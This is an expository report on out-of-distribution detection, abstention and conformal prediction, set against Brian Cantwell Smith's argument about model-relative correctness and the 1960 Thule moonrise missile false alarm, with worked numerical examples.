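# Out-of-distribution detection and abstention as answers to the argument that correctness is relative to a model

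## The 1960 moonrise alarm and the argument that correctness is relative to a model

Out-of-distribution detection is a group of machine learning methods for detecting when an input to a trained program does not resemble the program's training data. Abstention is the related practice of letting the program decline to answer, so that a person or a simpler routine can take over. Without them, a program that has learned to sort photographs into ten kinds will put every photograph into one of the ten, including a photograph of an eleventh kind of thing, and it may assign a high probability to that answer.

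In *The Limits of Correctness*, the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) described a similar weakness in ordinary programs. Engineers design a computer system around a model, a partial description of the part of the world the system will deal with. A mathematical proof that the program is correct shows only that it fits this model. Smith held that systems commonly fail because the model does not match the world. He wrote the paper for a congress of physicians campaigning against nuclear war, so its main example is a missile warning.

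A detector for unfamiliar inputs is meant to signal when the world does not match a program's model, so it looks like a reply to Smith. But the detector is also a program, designed around its own partial description of what counts as familiar. Whether detection and abstention answer the argument, narrow it, or only move the gap between model and world elsewhere depends on the method and on what people do when a program abstains.

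### The alarm at Thule

The United States set up the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a chain of three radar stations in Greenland, Alaska and northern England, to get at least fifteen minutes' notice of Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. The Greenland station, Thule, began operating on 1 October 1960, according to Thomas W. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the official account by the Air Force's Air Defense Command. Its four fixed antennas, each larger than a football field, swept two flat fans of radio energy across the sky, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7 degrees. A computer used the range, direction and speed of whatever crossed the fans to estimate its trajectory, and from that its place of impact.

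On 5 October the moon rose in front of the antennas. The station reported something crossing the lower fan and, twenty minutes later, something crossing the upper one. The display at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado went to alarm level five, the highest level.

According to Smith, the officers who conferred about the warning used common sense to dismiss it. The system was new, relations with Moscow were not especially tense, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York, a fact no radar could have supplied.

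The other accounts agree that the moon caused the alarm but differ on most other details. Stone and Banner (2000), in *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets*, credit an Air Force captain at Thule, who asked for time, switched off the transmitter in the sector producing the alarms, and noticed that the echoes stopped. That check rules out electrical noise in the receiver, but it does not by itself distinguish the moon from a missile, since echoes from either would stop. They also date the alarm to 6 September, before the station was in service, which is probably a mistake. In Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, Brainerd Holmes, the engineer in charge of the project, gets out of bed in New Jersey and solves the puzzle over the telephone. David Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, repeats the claim that the system reported an attack with 99.9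 percent certainty, and notes that some versions of the story describe calm officers and others a sense of panic.

Ray gives perhaps the most useful reason for the dismissal. The staff at NORAD treated the alarm as false because no predictions of impact followed it. A program could in principle have tested for that inconsistency in the system's own output, whereas Khrushchev's itinerary was knowledge from outside the system. The officers may well have used both kinds of evidence. But Smith mentions only common sense, so his version makes the dismissal look more dependent on human knowledge of the world than the official history does.

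The designers had considered false alarms. The Air Force's requirement of November 1957 called for a system that would reject echoes from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but it did not mention the moon. A spending ceiling had also postponed the tracking radars planned for Thule, which could follow a single object and so reduce the rate of false alarms. Construction of the first one began only that October.

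Engineers then patched the system so that moon echoes no longer reached the computer. Test equipment and vehicles driving near the reflectors caused the next false reports, followed by satellites and their debris, until a modification in July 1961 screened these out as well. Engineers solved each of these problems, as Ray records, but the designers could complete the list of problems only by running the system.

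### Program, specification, model and world

Smith's argument starts from how people build such systems. Someone designing a machine to administer a drug has to decide which facts about the patient matter. They might include body weight and treat the rate of absorption as some function of it, but leave out the patient's taste in music. This selection is the model, and the program works entirely in its terms. Many traffic lights model a waiting vehicle as a quantity of metal above a buried sensor, so cyclists can wait a long time at a red light because their bicycles contain too little iron. Smith insisted that leaving things out is not a defect, because a description that left out nothing would be useless for reasoning. But the program's actions also affect what the model leaves out, since the drug goes into the whole patient.

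There are then two relations, one between program and model and one between model and world. Logicians have a precise theory, called model theory, of how formal descriptions relate to a model. Smith wrote that nobody had a theory of how a model relates to the world, and that it was unclear whether a formal one was possible.

A proof of correctness needs a specification, which describes what the system should achieve, and a program, which describes how, usually step by step. For a milk round, the specification might require one delivery to every shop over the shortest total distance, and the program would list the turns and stops. The proof shows that any system that follows the program meets the specification. Because the program and specification are written in the model's vocabulary, the proof covers every situation the model can describe, but no others.

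Programmers already accepted one consequence of the argument, that the specification may be wrong. Smith's example is a program for splitting a number into two factors. Given C, the program must produce A and B such that A × B = C. Someone writes the program, proves that it meets this specification, and tries it on 14, hoping for 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14. The proof is still valid, because the program returns 1 and C for every C and the specification permits that. If the specification is amended so that neither A nor B may equal 1, a program that returns −1 and −14 still meets it. The proof shows only that two formal descriptions agree. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" and to stop using the word "correctness".

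The factoring bug is a mismatch between what the author wanted and what the author wrote down. The moon is a worse problem because the author hadn't thought of it at all. If the engineers of 1960 had written a formal specification for the warning system, both the specification and the program would have had terms for missiles, trajectories and impact points, but probably not for the moon. The engineers could then have proved that the program met the specification, and the alarm would still have sounded.

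Writing a more careful specification does not obviously help. Smith asks his readers to imagine a contract for a refrigerator that stays between 3 and 6 degrees inside, uses no more than 200 watts and has half a cubic metre of space. A cold plastic bag could meet these terms, and so could a cabinet that hurls projectiles when the door opens. A good refrigerator would fail them if its owner ran a toaster inside it. People use common sense to supply what a contract leaves out, but the programs of 1985 had no common sense.

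Testing might reveal the missing moon where a proof would not, but that depends on where the tests come from. A simulation takes its inputs from a model, so it checks the program against the model again without checking the model against the world. A designer who has not thought of the moon will not simulate a moonrise. Smith had much more respect for real-world trials, but he pointed out that the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield, would need an estimated ten million lines of code and could never have such a trial short of a nuclear war.

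A simulation even caused a false alarm. According to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers somehow got into the live warning display on 9 November 1979. This corrects Smith's account, in which an operator mounted a training tape of a full Soviet attack on a spare computer, which by chance took over when the main machine ran into trouble. Nobody had loaded a wrong tape, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure. Ten fighters took off. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, heard by telephone of 250 missiles and then of 2,200. According to the memoirs of Robert Gates, later the director of the CIA, Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when word came that the other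 warning systems showed no launches.

This case is harder than the moonrise for anyone who hopes to catch errors by looking for unfamiliar inputs. People had deliberately made the data resemble an attack, so a test for unfamiliar inputs would have accepted it. A second, independent set of sensors exposed it.

### Feedback, and its four conditions

Smith did allow one way to correct a model against the world, which is to act on it. An industrial robot, for example, forms an internal picture of a wheel moving along a conveyor belt and reaches for it, and force sensors register whether its claws close on the wheel. A system can learn from such an action how good its model was only if it can sense what happened adequately, assess what it sensed (including telling a success from a failure), revise the model, and survive its mistakes in the meantime.

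Thule met all four, if we count the people as part of the system. The echoes were available to examine, and a captain could switch off a transmitter to learn more about them. Officers could judge that an attack without predicted impacts was probably no attack. Engineers could rebuild the receiver. The alarm did not fire anything itself, so a wrong warning caused some hours of fright. Without the people, the system would have had only its sensing and whatever checks the designers had thought to include. The arrangement was fragile even with the people there. Smith mentions that an attempt to override the alarm failed at first because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable.

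In 1985 he was worried about proposals to launch missiles automatically within seconds of a warning. Such a system has no room for mistakes, so being able to assess or revise it afterwards hardly matters. He did not think replacing the computer with a person would help if the person had the same few seconds, since people also reason with partial models. He observed that we call people reliable rather than correct, and that we expect them to depart from their instructions when the instructions stop fitting the case. A soldier who follows orders blindly can be court-martialed. He ends the paper by predicting that "there will always be another moon-rise".

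This kind of feedback comes after the system has acted. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to provide a warning before the system acts, using the input alone. Smith did not discuss this possibility.

### Ladkin's reply

Peter Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, thought that Smith had claimed far too much. He wrote that he would sleep more easily if someone really did prove all those systems correct. He objected mainly to the premise that every program rests on a model which "does violence" to its subject.

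A tenth-scale aircraft in a wind tunnel is what Ladkin calls a facsimile, a separate object that shares some properties with the real aircraft and differs in others, such as length. An abstraction leaves properties out, which need not distort anything. The statement that a bowl holds five oranges omits almost everything about the oranges and is still exactly true. Ladkin complains that Smith gives no argument for the claim that abstraction distorts.

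Ladkin adds a point that George Berkeley made in the eighteenth century against a theory of perception usually credited to John Locke. On that theory, people perceive only ideas in their heads, which outside objects somehow cause. Berkeley asked how anyone could then tell whether an idea resembled its object. Ladkin applies the question to engineering. If designers could reach the world only through facsimiles, they could never compare a facsimile with the thing itself, so they couldn't know whether their model was of an aircraft or of something else. But they evidently can make the comparison, so they have some access to the world that does not pass through the facsimile, and in at least some cases they could write the specification from that.

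He argues that engineers can therefore prove some requirements outright. A program that computes the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers deals only with arithmetic, so there is nothing else for its model to leave out. Chips do break, but engineers can write the requirement as "either the hardware has failed or the answer is right" and prove that. A system with human operators can have a conditional requirement, which says that a given property holds if the operators follow their manual.

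This counts against the universal claim, and Smith partly concedes it when he calls the relation between model and world relatively unproblematic in mathematics. But it doesn't resolve the moonrise case. Ladkin lists the missile early-warning system and the drug dispenser among the cases where nobody may be able to establish precisely that the system does what its users intend. Programs that learn from examples seem to belong firmly in the same group. Nobody has a condition on pixel brightness that picks out all and only the photographs of bicycles. If someone did, there would be little reason to train a program on examples.

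The jacket argument is also limited, because a description can be true and undistorted but still omit the one thing the decision depends on.

### Scores, thresholds and refusals

Machine learning practitioners often call the trained program itself a "model". To avoid confusion, this report uses "model" only in Smith's sense, a partial description of the world that people use to design a system. It calls the trained program a classifier if it assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, or a network if it consists of layers of simple connected units, as most now do. The training data come from some source, which statisticians describe as a probability distribution. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from any other.

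Suppose a machine is trained to sort two kinds of coin by weight, one of 5 grams and one of 8. Distribution shift is any difference between the coins in its training data and the coins people put into it. If the coins in circulation have worn thin, they weigh a little less but the old labels still apply. This is called covariate shift, and the machine may or may not classify the worn coins correctly. If tourists put in foreign coins, the shift is semantic because neither label applies, so either answer the machine gives is wrong.

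A detector computes a score for each input and flags the input when the score crosses a threshold. Here the score can be the distance, in milligrams, between the coin's weight and the nearer of the two standard weights. Suppose twenty genuine coins score 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 40, and five foreign coins score 9, 31, 75, 120 and 300. To accept 95 percent of the genuine coins, or 19 of the 20, the machine has to accept every score up to 38. It then also accepts two of the five foreign coins, those at 9 and 31. The share of foreign coins accepted, here 40 percent, is called the FPR@95 (false positive rate at 95 percent acceptance), and lower is better.

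The area under the receiver operating characteristic (AUROC), a term that comes from radar, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random foreign coin scores higher than a random genuine one. Five foreign and twenty genuine coins make 100 pairs. The foreign coins at 75, 120 and 300 outscore all twenty genuine ones, which gives 60 pairs. The coin at 31 outscores fifteen, and the coin at 9 outscores four. The detector therefore ranks 79 of the 100 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

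The two measures can change by very different amounts. If the coin at 31 had scored 37, the AUROC would have been 0.82 and the FPR@95 still 40 percent. If it had scored 39, the AUROC would have been 0.83, but the FPR@95 would have dropped to 20 percent. Neither measure depends on how common foreign coins are. With the original scores, if one coin in a thousand is foreign, the threshold flags about fifty good coins in every thousand and has only a 60 percent chance of flagging the foreign one.

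Both figures also depend on which foreign coins the tester used. Smith's complaint about simulation applies here too. The AUROC of 0.79 is relative to those five coins, and a sixth, from a country nobody considered, might weigh exactly 5 grams.

Abstention, or rejection, means that the machine does not name the coin. A classifier together with a rule that decides which inputs it answers is a selective classifier. Engineers had such a reject rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters, well before Smith's paper. Coverage is the share of inputs that the classifier answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those. In the example, the machine answers 21 coins out of 25, a coverage of 84 percent. If it names all the genuine coins among them correctly, its only errors are the two foreign coins, so its selective risk is 2 in 21, or about 9.5 percent. If it had answered for all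 25 coins, the error rate would have been 20 percent. The other four coins, one of which is genuine, go to the fallback, which is whatever the system or its operators do after an abstention. The machine might drop them into a return tray, or an attendant might look at them.

### Whether a novelty detector would have caught the moon

The moon seems at first to be an easy case for out-of-distribution detection. It is about 384,400 km away, so a radar pulse takes about 2.56 seconds to get there and back. Stone and Banner put the warning system's range at 4,800 km, and an echo from that distance takes 32 milliseconds. The moon's echo delay was therefore eighty times the longest that any missile could produce, and a detector that scored echoes by delay would have rejected it at any reasonable threshold.

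But this assumes that the receiver can tell which pulse an echo belongs to. A pulsed radar transmits at regular intervals, and a simple receiver measures only the time since the latest pulse. If the interval were 40 milliseconds (a round number for illustration, not a record of Thule's actual setting), 64 complete intervals, or 2.56 seconds, would pass while an echo from the Moon was travelling, and it would arrive about 4.4 milliseconds after the latest pulse. The receiver would record only those 4.4 milliseconds, which at the speed of light, there and back, correspond to about 670 km, an unremarkable distance for a missile. In general, if d is the distance, c the speed of light and T the interval, the receiver keeps only the remainder of 2d/c after division by T. With T at 40 milliseconds, any two objects whose distances differ by a multiple of about 6,000 km give the same reading. This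 fits the description in Time, in which the pulses came back after 2.6 seconds and looked on the screens exactly like echoes from much nearer missiles.

A detector fitted to such readings would have given the moon an ordinary score, even if it had an excellent AUROC on meteors. An echo did arrive 4.4 milliseconds after a pulse, so the recorded number is an abstraction of the kind Ladkin defends, a true statement that leaves things out. The mistake is to assume that the echo belongs to the latest pulse. In the example, that assumption holds for everything nearer than 6,000 km, the range the designers had in mind.

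Stone and Banner report that the contractor's first proposal removed most, but not all, of the moon echoes. Then a member of a team from Lincoln Laboratory, which had helped to design the radars, realised that changing the operating frequency about every two seconds would remove the rest. A missile's echo nearly always returns while the receiver is still tuned to the frequency that was sent, but the moon's echo returns after the change, so the receiver doesn't detect it. It took someone who already knew about the moon to think of this fix, which adds the information that had been missing, because a pulse's frequency now shows roughly when it was sent.

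Gene P. McManus, a former technician at Thule, recalls in *BMEWS* (1996) that the angles, speeds and Doppler readings (frequency shifts that show how fast an object is approaching) did not fit a real threat, and that the number of echoes overwhelmed the computer. His details need some caution, because he was writing decades later and has the warnings going to Cheyenne Mountain when the command post was still at Ent Air Force Base. But Ray's figures also suggest that the echoes did not fit a missile. Ray reports twenty minutes between the lower and the upper fan, and a missile whose entire flight lasts, by his figures, 33 to 46 minutes would hardly spend twenty of them climbing three and a half degrees. If that is right, a detector that scored speed, or the time between the fans, might well have flagged the moon where one that scored the folded delay could not. A detector can use only the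 information its representation keeps, and only the part of it that somebody has decided to score. The people who make both choices rely on the same partial description of the world as the people who built the radar.

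## A character reader that may decline to answer

In *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957), C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out when a character-reading machine should name a character and when it should reject the input. He wrote the machine's model of the world as equations, so it is easy to see what he left out. The machine had to read numerals and a few symbols printed in magnetic ink on cheques. A reading head turned each character into a varying voltage, and a delay line held a row of voltage samples so that the circuits could compare the whole row with every known character at once. Worn printing and electrical noise meant that the samples seldom matched any character exactly. Chow restated his result more simply in 1970, and Ashok Agrawala reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977).

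### Chow's rule

The penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for an error, and d for a rejection, whatever the character is, where d is between 0 and 1. The machine computes the probability of each character given the samples, and p is the highest of these probabilities. If the machine names the character with probability p, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected penalty is 1 − p. Rejecting therefore has a lower expected penalty when d is less than 1 − p, or equivalently, when p is less than 1 − d.

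Suppose d is 0.2, so the threshold is 0.8, and a smudged character has a probability of 0.75 of being a 3 and 0.25 of being an 8. Answering "3" has an expected loss of 0.25 and rejecting has a loss of 0.2, so the machine rejects. If the probabilities were 0.85 and 0.15, answering "3" would have an expected loss of only 0.15, and the machine would give that answer.

Chow proved that no other rule with the same error rate rejects fewer characters. The rejected ones go to what he called exceptional handling, "such as rescan or manual inspection", and d measures how undesirable that fallback is compared with a mistake. If d were 1, the machine would never reject anything. Many tests of language models use this kind of scoring, giving a blank the same mark as a wrong answer.

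### An input that belongs to neither class

The rule also works on the coin machine. Suppose its scale is imprecise, and its readings for the 5-gram and 8-gram coins each scatter in a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a gram. If the two coins are equally common, a reading of 6.5 grams, halfway between them, gives each a probability of 0.5. For every gram above that, the odds for the heavier coin multiply by e¹², or about 160,000. With d at 0.2, the machine rejects only readings between about 6.38 and 6.62 grams.

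Now suppose someone puts in a foreign coin that weighs 6.9 grams. The formula gives the 8-gram coin a probability of 0.99, well above 0.8, so the machine answers. It calculates an expected loss of about 0.01, but the actual loss is 1, as it is for any foreign coin that the machine names. The probability is even higher for a foreign coin of 20 grams. That coin is 24 standard deviations away from the nearest genuine coin, yet the formula puts the odds that it is an 8-gram coin at about 10⁷⁰ to 1.

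Lowering d does little to help. A small enough d would reject the 6.9-gram coin, along with more genuine coins, but rejecting the 20-gram coin would require a d below 10⁻⁷⁰. The rule rejects inputs that are ambiguous between the known classes, and a very strange input may not be ambiguous.

The reason is that the third equation of Chow's 1957 paper makes the probabilities of the known characters add up to 1. When a coin fits both descriptions very badly, their probabilities must still add up to 1, and the description that fits slightly better gets nearly all of it. Both of Chow's proofs also begin by deleting any input to which the equations give a probability density of zero. This is mathematically harmless, since such inputs never occur if the equations are true, but it is a clear example of what Smith was complaining about.

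One variant in the 1957 paper comes close to a novelty detector, apparently by accident. If the noise has hard limits, each character can produce only certain samples. The machine then names a character when only that character could have produced the samples, and rejects them otherwise. Taken literally, this rule also rejects samples that no character could have produced, so it would reject the 20-gram coin. But Chow's explanation of the rejections mentions only samples that several characters could have produced.

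He took the styles of the characters and the statistics of the noise as given, and admitted that a realistic estimate of the noise is usually hard to get. He advised designing the characters well and controlling the printing. This closes Smith's gap by changing the world to fit the model. It works well for cheques, because the banks control the printing, but it would not have helped much with the moon, which the system's designers could not change.

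The 1970 paper adds a way to calculate the machine's error rate from the probabilities it computes, without anyone checking its answers. If an accepted character has a highest probability of p, its chance of being wrong is 1 − p. Chow recommended this method because finding errors by human inspection was slow and expensive. In the coin example, the calculation would give an error rate near zero even for a bag full of 20-gram coins. Chow also suggested measuring the real trade-off between errors and rejections, "though laboriously", and comparing it with the one that the assumptions predict. A large difference shows that the assumptions are wrong, but making the measurement requires someone to supply the true answers.

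### Choosing the threshold from labelled examples

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, started from labelled examples instead. They wanted a rule that needed neither true probabilities nor a value for d because, as they point out, it is hard to say how bad it is when a car's autopilot hands over to the driver. The user chooses a target for the selective risk, say 1 percent, and a small allowed probability δ of missing it.

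The method takes a trained classifier and any score that ranks its answers by confidence. Geifman and El-Yaniv mostly used the network's largest output as the score. The outputs are positive and add up to 1, but they need not be accurate probabilities. They then took labelled images that the network had not seen in training, set a threshold, and counted the errors among the images that scored above it.

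That count alone would be too optimistic. Suppose 500 images lie above the threshold and the classifier gets all of them right. Its true error rate on such images could still be some b above zero, if the sample was a lucky one. The chance of 500 correct answers would then be (1 − b)⁵⁰⁰. Setting this equal to a δ of 0.001 gives a b of about 1.4 percent, which is the bound the method can guarantee. If the bound is below the target, the method lowers the threshold to answer more images. Otherwise it raises the threshold. Each step halves the range of thresholds left to search, so 5,000 images take 13 steps. Every step is another opportunity for a lucky sample, so the method divides δ by 13, which raises the bound in the example to 1.9 percent.

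On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network misclassified about 6.5 percent of images when it had to answer them all. With a target error rate of 1 percent, it answered 78.6 percent of the test images and got 0.92 percent of those wrong. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the network answered almost 60 percent of the images, and the method guaranteed that the right label would be among its top five guesses for 98 percent of those.

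This is a considerable improvement on Chow's position. If the confidence score is bad, the method answers fewer images or fails to reach its target, but the bound it reports remains valid. The method still assumes that the labelled images and all future ones are independent draws from the same distribution.

Suppose 950 of 1,000 inputs are ordinary CIFAR-10 images and the other 50 belong to none of the ten classes. At the rates above, the classifier answers about 746 of the ordinary images and gets 7 wrong. If half of the remaining 50 score above the threshold, it also answers those 25, all wrongly. The selective risk is then 32 in 771, or 4.2 percent, more than four times the promised figure. The risk can be much higher when an adversary chooses the inputs. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) note in *Beyond Perturbations* that if the rule for abstaining is fixed without looking at the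 test inputs, an adversary who finds one accepted error can repeat it.

### A guarantee from ranks

When a program predicts a number, an interval is often more useful than a refusal to answer. Conformal prediction adds an interval to the output of any such program, or a set of possible labels to the output of a classifier. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes the common "split" version, which holds some labelled data out of training for calibration.

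Suppose a program predicts how much heat a building needs, in kilowatt-hours per square metre. An engineer runs it on 99 buildings that were not used in training and whose heating needs are known. For each building, she records how far off the prediction was as a score. If she will accept an error 10 percent of the time, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If that cut-off is 2.1 and the program predicts 20.0 for the next building, she reports an interval from 17.9 to 22.1.

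The next building also has a score, although she can't compute it yet. If nothing distinguishes this building from the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The interval contains the true value when the score is among the lowest 90, which has a probability of 90%. Statisticians call this probability coverage, but since coverage also means the share of inputs answered, "hit rate" is a less confusing name.

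The argument uses no facts about buildings or the program. A bad program gets the same 90 percent hit rate, but with very wide intervals. The argument assumes only exchangeability, meaning that the 100 buildings were equally likely to come in any order. In Smith's terms, exchangeability is the entire model. It is about as weak as a model can be, but it is still a claim about the world. If the next building has far more glass than any of the 99, its score may well be larger than all of theirs. If such buildings always produce errors above 2.1, the hit rate for them is zero, even though the proof is still valid.

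Shifts that look harmless can also break the guarantee. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that it failed when the images stayed the same and only the class frequencies changed. The 90 percent is an average, which could combine 95 percent on a common condition with 45 percent on one that makes up a tenth of cases. In a clinic where the second condition makes up half the cases, the hit rate would drop to 70 percent. The suggested remedy is to collect and label a new calibration set for each setting.

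The average hit rate can also be on target while the rate for some inputs is too low. In one experiment in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026), a tenth of the test images came from a corrupted version of CIFAR-10. Standard conformal prediction still had an overall hit rate of 90 percent, but it fell below that on the images for which the classifier was unreliable. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026), which aims to make these methods more stable, also warns that the overall guarantee implies nothing about subgroups.

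### How far the hit rate falls

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) measures the damage from distribution shift on seven engineering data sets. It compares twelve methods of producing intervals that should contain the true value 95 percent of the time. The easiest test uses cases from the same source as the training data. The "soft" shift favours cases at one end of a physical quantity's range, such as temperature, but still overlaps with the training data. The "hard" shift uses conditions that were rare or absent in training, such as higher ship speeds or a new kind of engine fault.

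Split conformal prediction had an average hit rate of 96 percent on the easiest test, 89 percent under soft shift and 48 percent under hard shift. The other methods that always gave an interval had hit rates between 40 and 75 percent under hard shift. On one data set a method covered every case, but its intervals were twice as wide as the whole range of true values, so it was effectively abstaining.

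The heating data show how the failure happens. The programs had trained on designs with a glazing area of at most 25 percent, and the test designs had 40 percent. Split conformal prediction was right for 3 percent of them. Its underlying program uses decision trees, which divide cases by cut-off values, so increasing the glazing beyond the last cut-off doesn't change the prediction. Two related methods predicted an average of 22.8 at 40 percent glazing, exactly what they had learned at 25 percent, while the true average was 25.4. Calibration had set the width of the intervals using buildings on which the program did well, so the intervals were far too narrow for the test designs.

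One of the twelve methods could abstain. It uses unlabelled inputs from the new conditions to give more weight to calibration cases that resemble them, and returns an infinite interval when the weighted cases cannot support a finite one. Under hard shift it abstained on 85 percent of cases on average, which seems appropriate. In the concrete data, where the test specimens were older than any in training, it answered only 3 percent of cases, about eight in each run, and its intervals contained the true strength for two thirds of those. Eight cases are too few to estimate that rate precisely, but they show that a method can abstain nearly all the time and still be unreliable when it answers.

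Exchangeability can fail even when conditions have not changed. The engine data contain many rows of readings from each engine. When Lawal and colleagues drew the calibration set at random from all the rows, the same engines appeared in both training and calibration. The program did unusually well on engines from its training data, so the calibration scores were too small, and the hit rate on new engines was 90 percent. When they kept all the rows from each engine in the same set, the hit rate was 96 percent. The theorem does not identify which rows come from the same engine, so somebody had to supply that fact, as with the frequency change at Thule.

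### Adjusting the interval after each answer

Gibbs and Candès's adaptive conformal inference does not require exchangeability. It makes predictions one at a time and, after each one, uses the true value to adjust the next interval.

Let α be the error rate the user wants, say 0.1, and let αₜ be the rate that the method uses to choose its cut-off at step t. Let errₜ be 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 if it did not. The update rule is

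αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where γ is a small step size, 0.005 in their experiments. After a miss, the working rate drops by 0.0045 and the next interval tends to be wider. After a hit, it rises by 0.0005 and the interval tends to shrink. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the working rate stays level only if the intervals miss a tenth of the time.

The proof starts by bounding αₜ. If αₜ falls below 0, the method returns the whole number line, which cannot miss, so αₜ goes up at the next step. If αₜ rises above 1, the method returns an empty interval, which must miss, so αₜ goes down. Each step is smaller than γ, so αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

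Now add up the updates over n steps. Each αₜ in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels, so only the first and last remain. Rearranging what is left gives

(average of errₜ) − α = (α₁ − αₙ₊₁) / (γn)

The numerator on the right is at most about 1, while the denominator grows with n, so the average error rate approaches α. With α₁ at 0.1 and γ at 0.005, the average error rate differs from α by at most 181/n. After 10,000 predictions, it must lie between 8.2 and 11.8 percent.

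This argument holds wherever the data come from, even if they drift or jump, or an adversary chooses them. In that sense it answers one part of Smith's argument, because it gives a theorem about a program's record of errors that doesn't depend on a description of how the world produces the program's inputs.

The adaptive rule also seems to work in practice. Gibbs and Candès reconstructed the method that the *Washington Post* used on election night in 2020 to predict the presidential vote in each of about 3,000 American counties. They ordered the counties by time zone, from east to west, to imitate the order in which results arrive. With a fixed cut-off, the hit rate fell well below 90 percent whenever the results moved into a new time zone, but with the adaptive rule it stayed near 90 percent throughout. They found a similar result for share-price volatility, including that of the mortgage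 company Fannie Mae in the 2008 crisis.

But the guarantee covers only the average hit rate. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as weaker than the ordinary guarantee for this reason. A method that repeatedly returned the whole number line nine times and then an empty interval would have a hit rate of exactly 90 percent but would give its user no information. The average also takes time to settle. After 1,000 predictions, the bound above still allows an error rate of 28 percent. Starting from a working rate of 0.1, the method can miss 23 times in a row before the interval becomes infinite.

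How evenly the misses are spread depends on choices the theorem does not cover. In the share-price experiment, Gibbs and Candès divided each error by the size of the predicted volatility. When they used the raw error instead, the hit rate over any two-year period swung much further from 90 percent, even though the long-run guarantee was the same. They chose to divide by volatility because they knew errors tend to grow when markets are turbulent.

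The method also needs the true answer after every prediction. On election night, that answer arrives within hours, when a county finishes counting. Gibbs and Candès leave open the problem of answers that arrive late or in large batches. For a program that reads medical scans, a diagnosis may take months to arrive, and it will never arrive for scans that nobody follows up.

This is close to what Smith meant when he allowed that a system could correct its model by acting, if it could sense the result, assess it, revise the model and survive its mistakes. Adaptive conformal inference gets the result from outside and assesses it by checking whether a number lies in an interval. The revision is very limited, because the update changes a single number. It would widen the intervals of a radar program that kept mistaking the moon for something nearer, but it would not add the moon to the program's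 description of the sky. Engineers can also retrain the program, as Gibbs and Candès retrained their own model on recent share prices, though the theorem does not require it.

The comparison fails when survival is at stake. The proof counts every miss as 1, whether it concerns the vote in a small county or an attack warning, and it relies on later predictions to make up for earlier errors. In 1985, Smith worried about systems that might make no more predictions after an error.

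## A cat-and-dog classifier shown an airplane

Adaptive conformal inference uses outside feedback about its errors after it has made them. Many popular detectors work before anyone acts on the answer and use no outside information. They compute a score from the numbers an ordinary trained classifier produces for an input.

A network that sorts photographs works in two stages. Most of its layers reduce the photograph to a list of numbers called features, each of which rises or falls with some pattern in the image. For each class, the last layer then multiplies the features by weights and adds the results to get a number called a logit. The network's answer is the class with the highest logit. Training, not an engineer, sets the features by adjusting them until the logits put the training photographs into the right classes.

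### Three scores that let an airplane through

The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. If ℓₖ is the logit of class k, its softmax probability is

pₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

In 2017 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed using the largest of these probabilities as a baseline score for detecting unfamiliar inputs, with a lower score indicating a stranger input. This score plays the same role as Chow's p, although Chow used p only to find characters that were hard to tell apart.

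Suppose a network has learned two features for telling cats from dogs, one that responds to pointed ears and one that responds to a long muzzle. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the ear feature be the cat logit and the muzzle feature the dog logit. A typical dog has an ear reading of 1 and a muzzle reading of 4, so the network assigns "dog" a probability of e⁴ / (e¹ + e⁴), or 95 percent. An airplane has nothing much like ears, so its ear reading is 0.5, but its long nose gives a muzzle reading of 6. The network therefore assigns "dog" a probability of e⁶ / (e⁰·⁵ + e⁶), or 99.6 percent, which is higher than for the typical dog.

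Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. An image with readings of 0 and 3 also gets 95 percent for "dog", although both readings are weaker. The energy score, which Weitang Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, takes the overall size into account:

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(ℓₖ)

Images with lower energy count as more familiar. The typical dog has an energy of −4.05 and the weaker image −3.05, so the score separates those two. But the airplane's energy is −6.00, so it counts as more familiar than either.

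The third score ignores the logits and measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training images. Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed it in 2018, using a distance named after the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis:

M(x) = minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

Here z is the list of features, μₖ is the average list for class k, and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how much the features vary together. Dividing by S makes a deviation count for less in directions where the training images vary a lot. If the two features vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, M is the ordinary squared distance to the nearest class average. For the airplane that is 0.5² + 2², or 4.25. If the features follow bell curves, about 12 percent of real dogs are farther than that from the dog average. A threshold that accepts 95 percent of dogs would be about 6, so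 this test also accepts the airplane.

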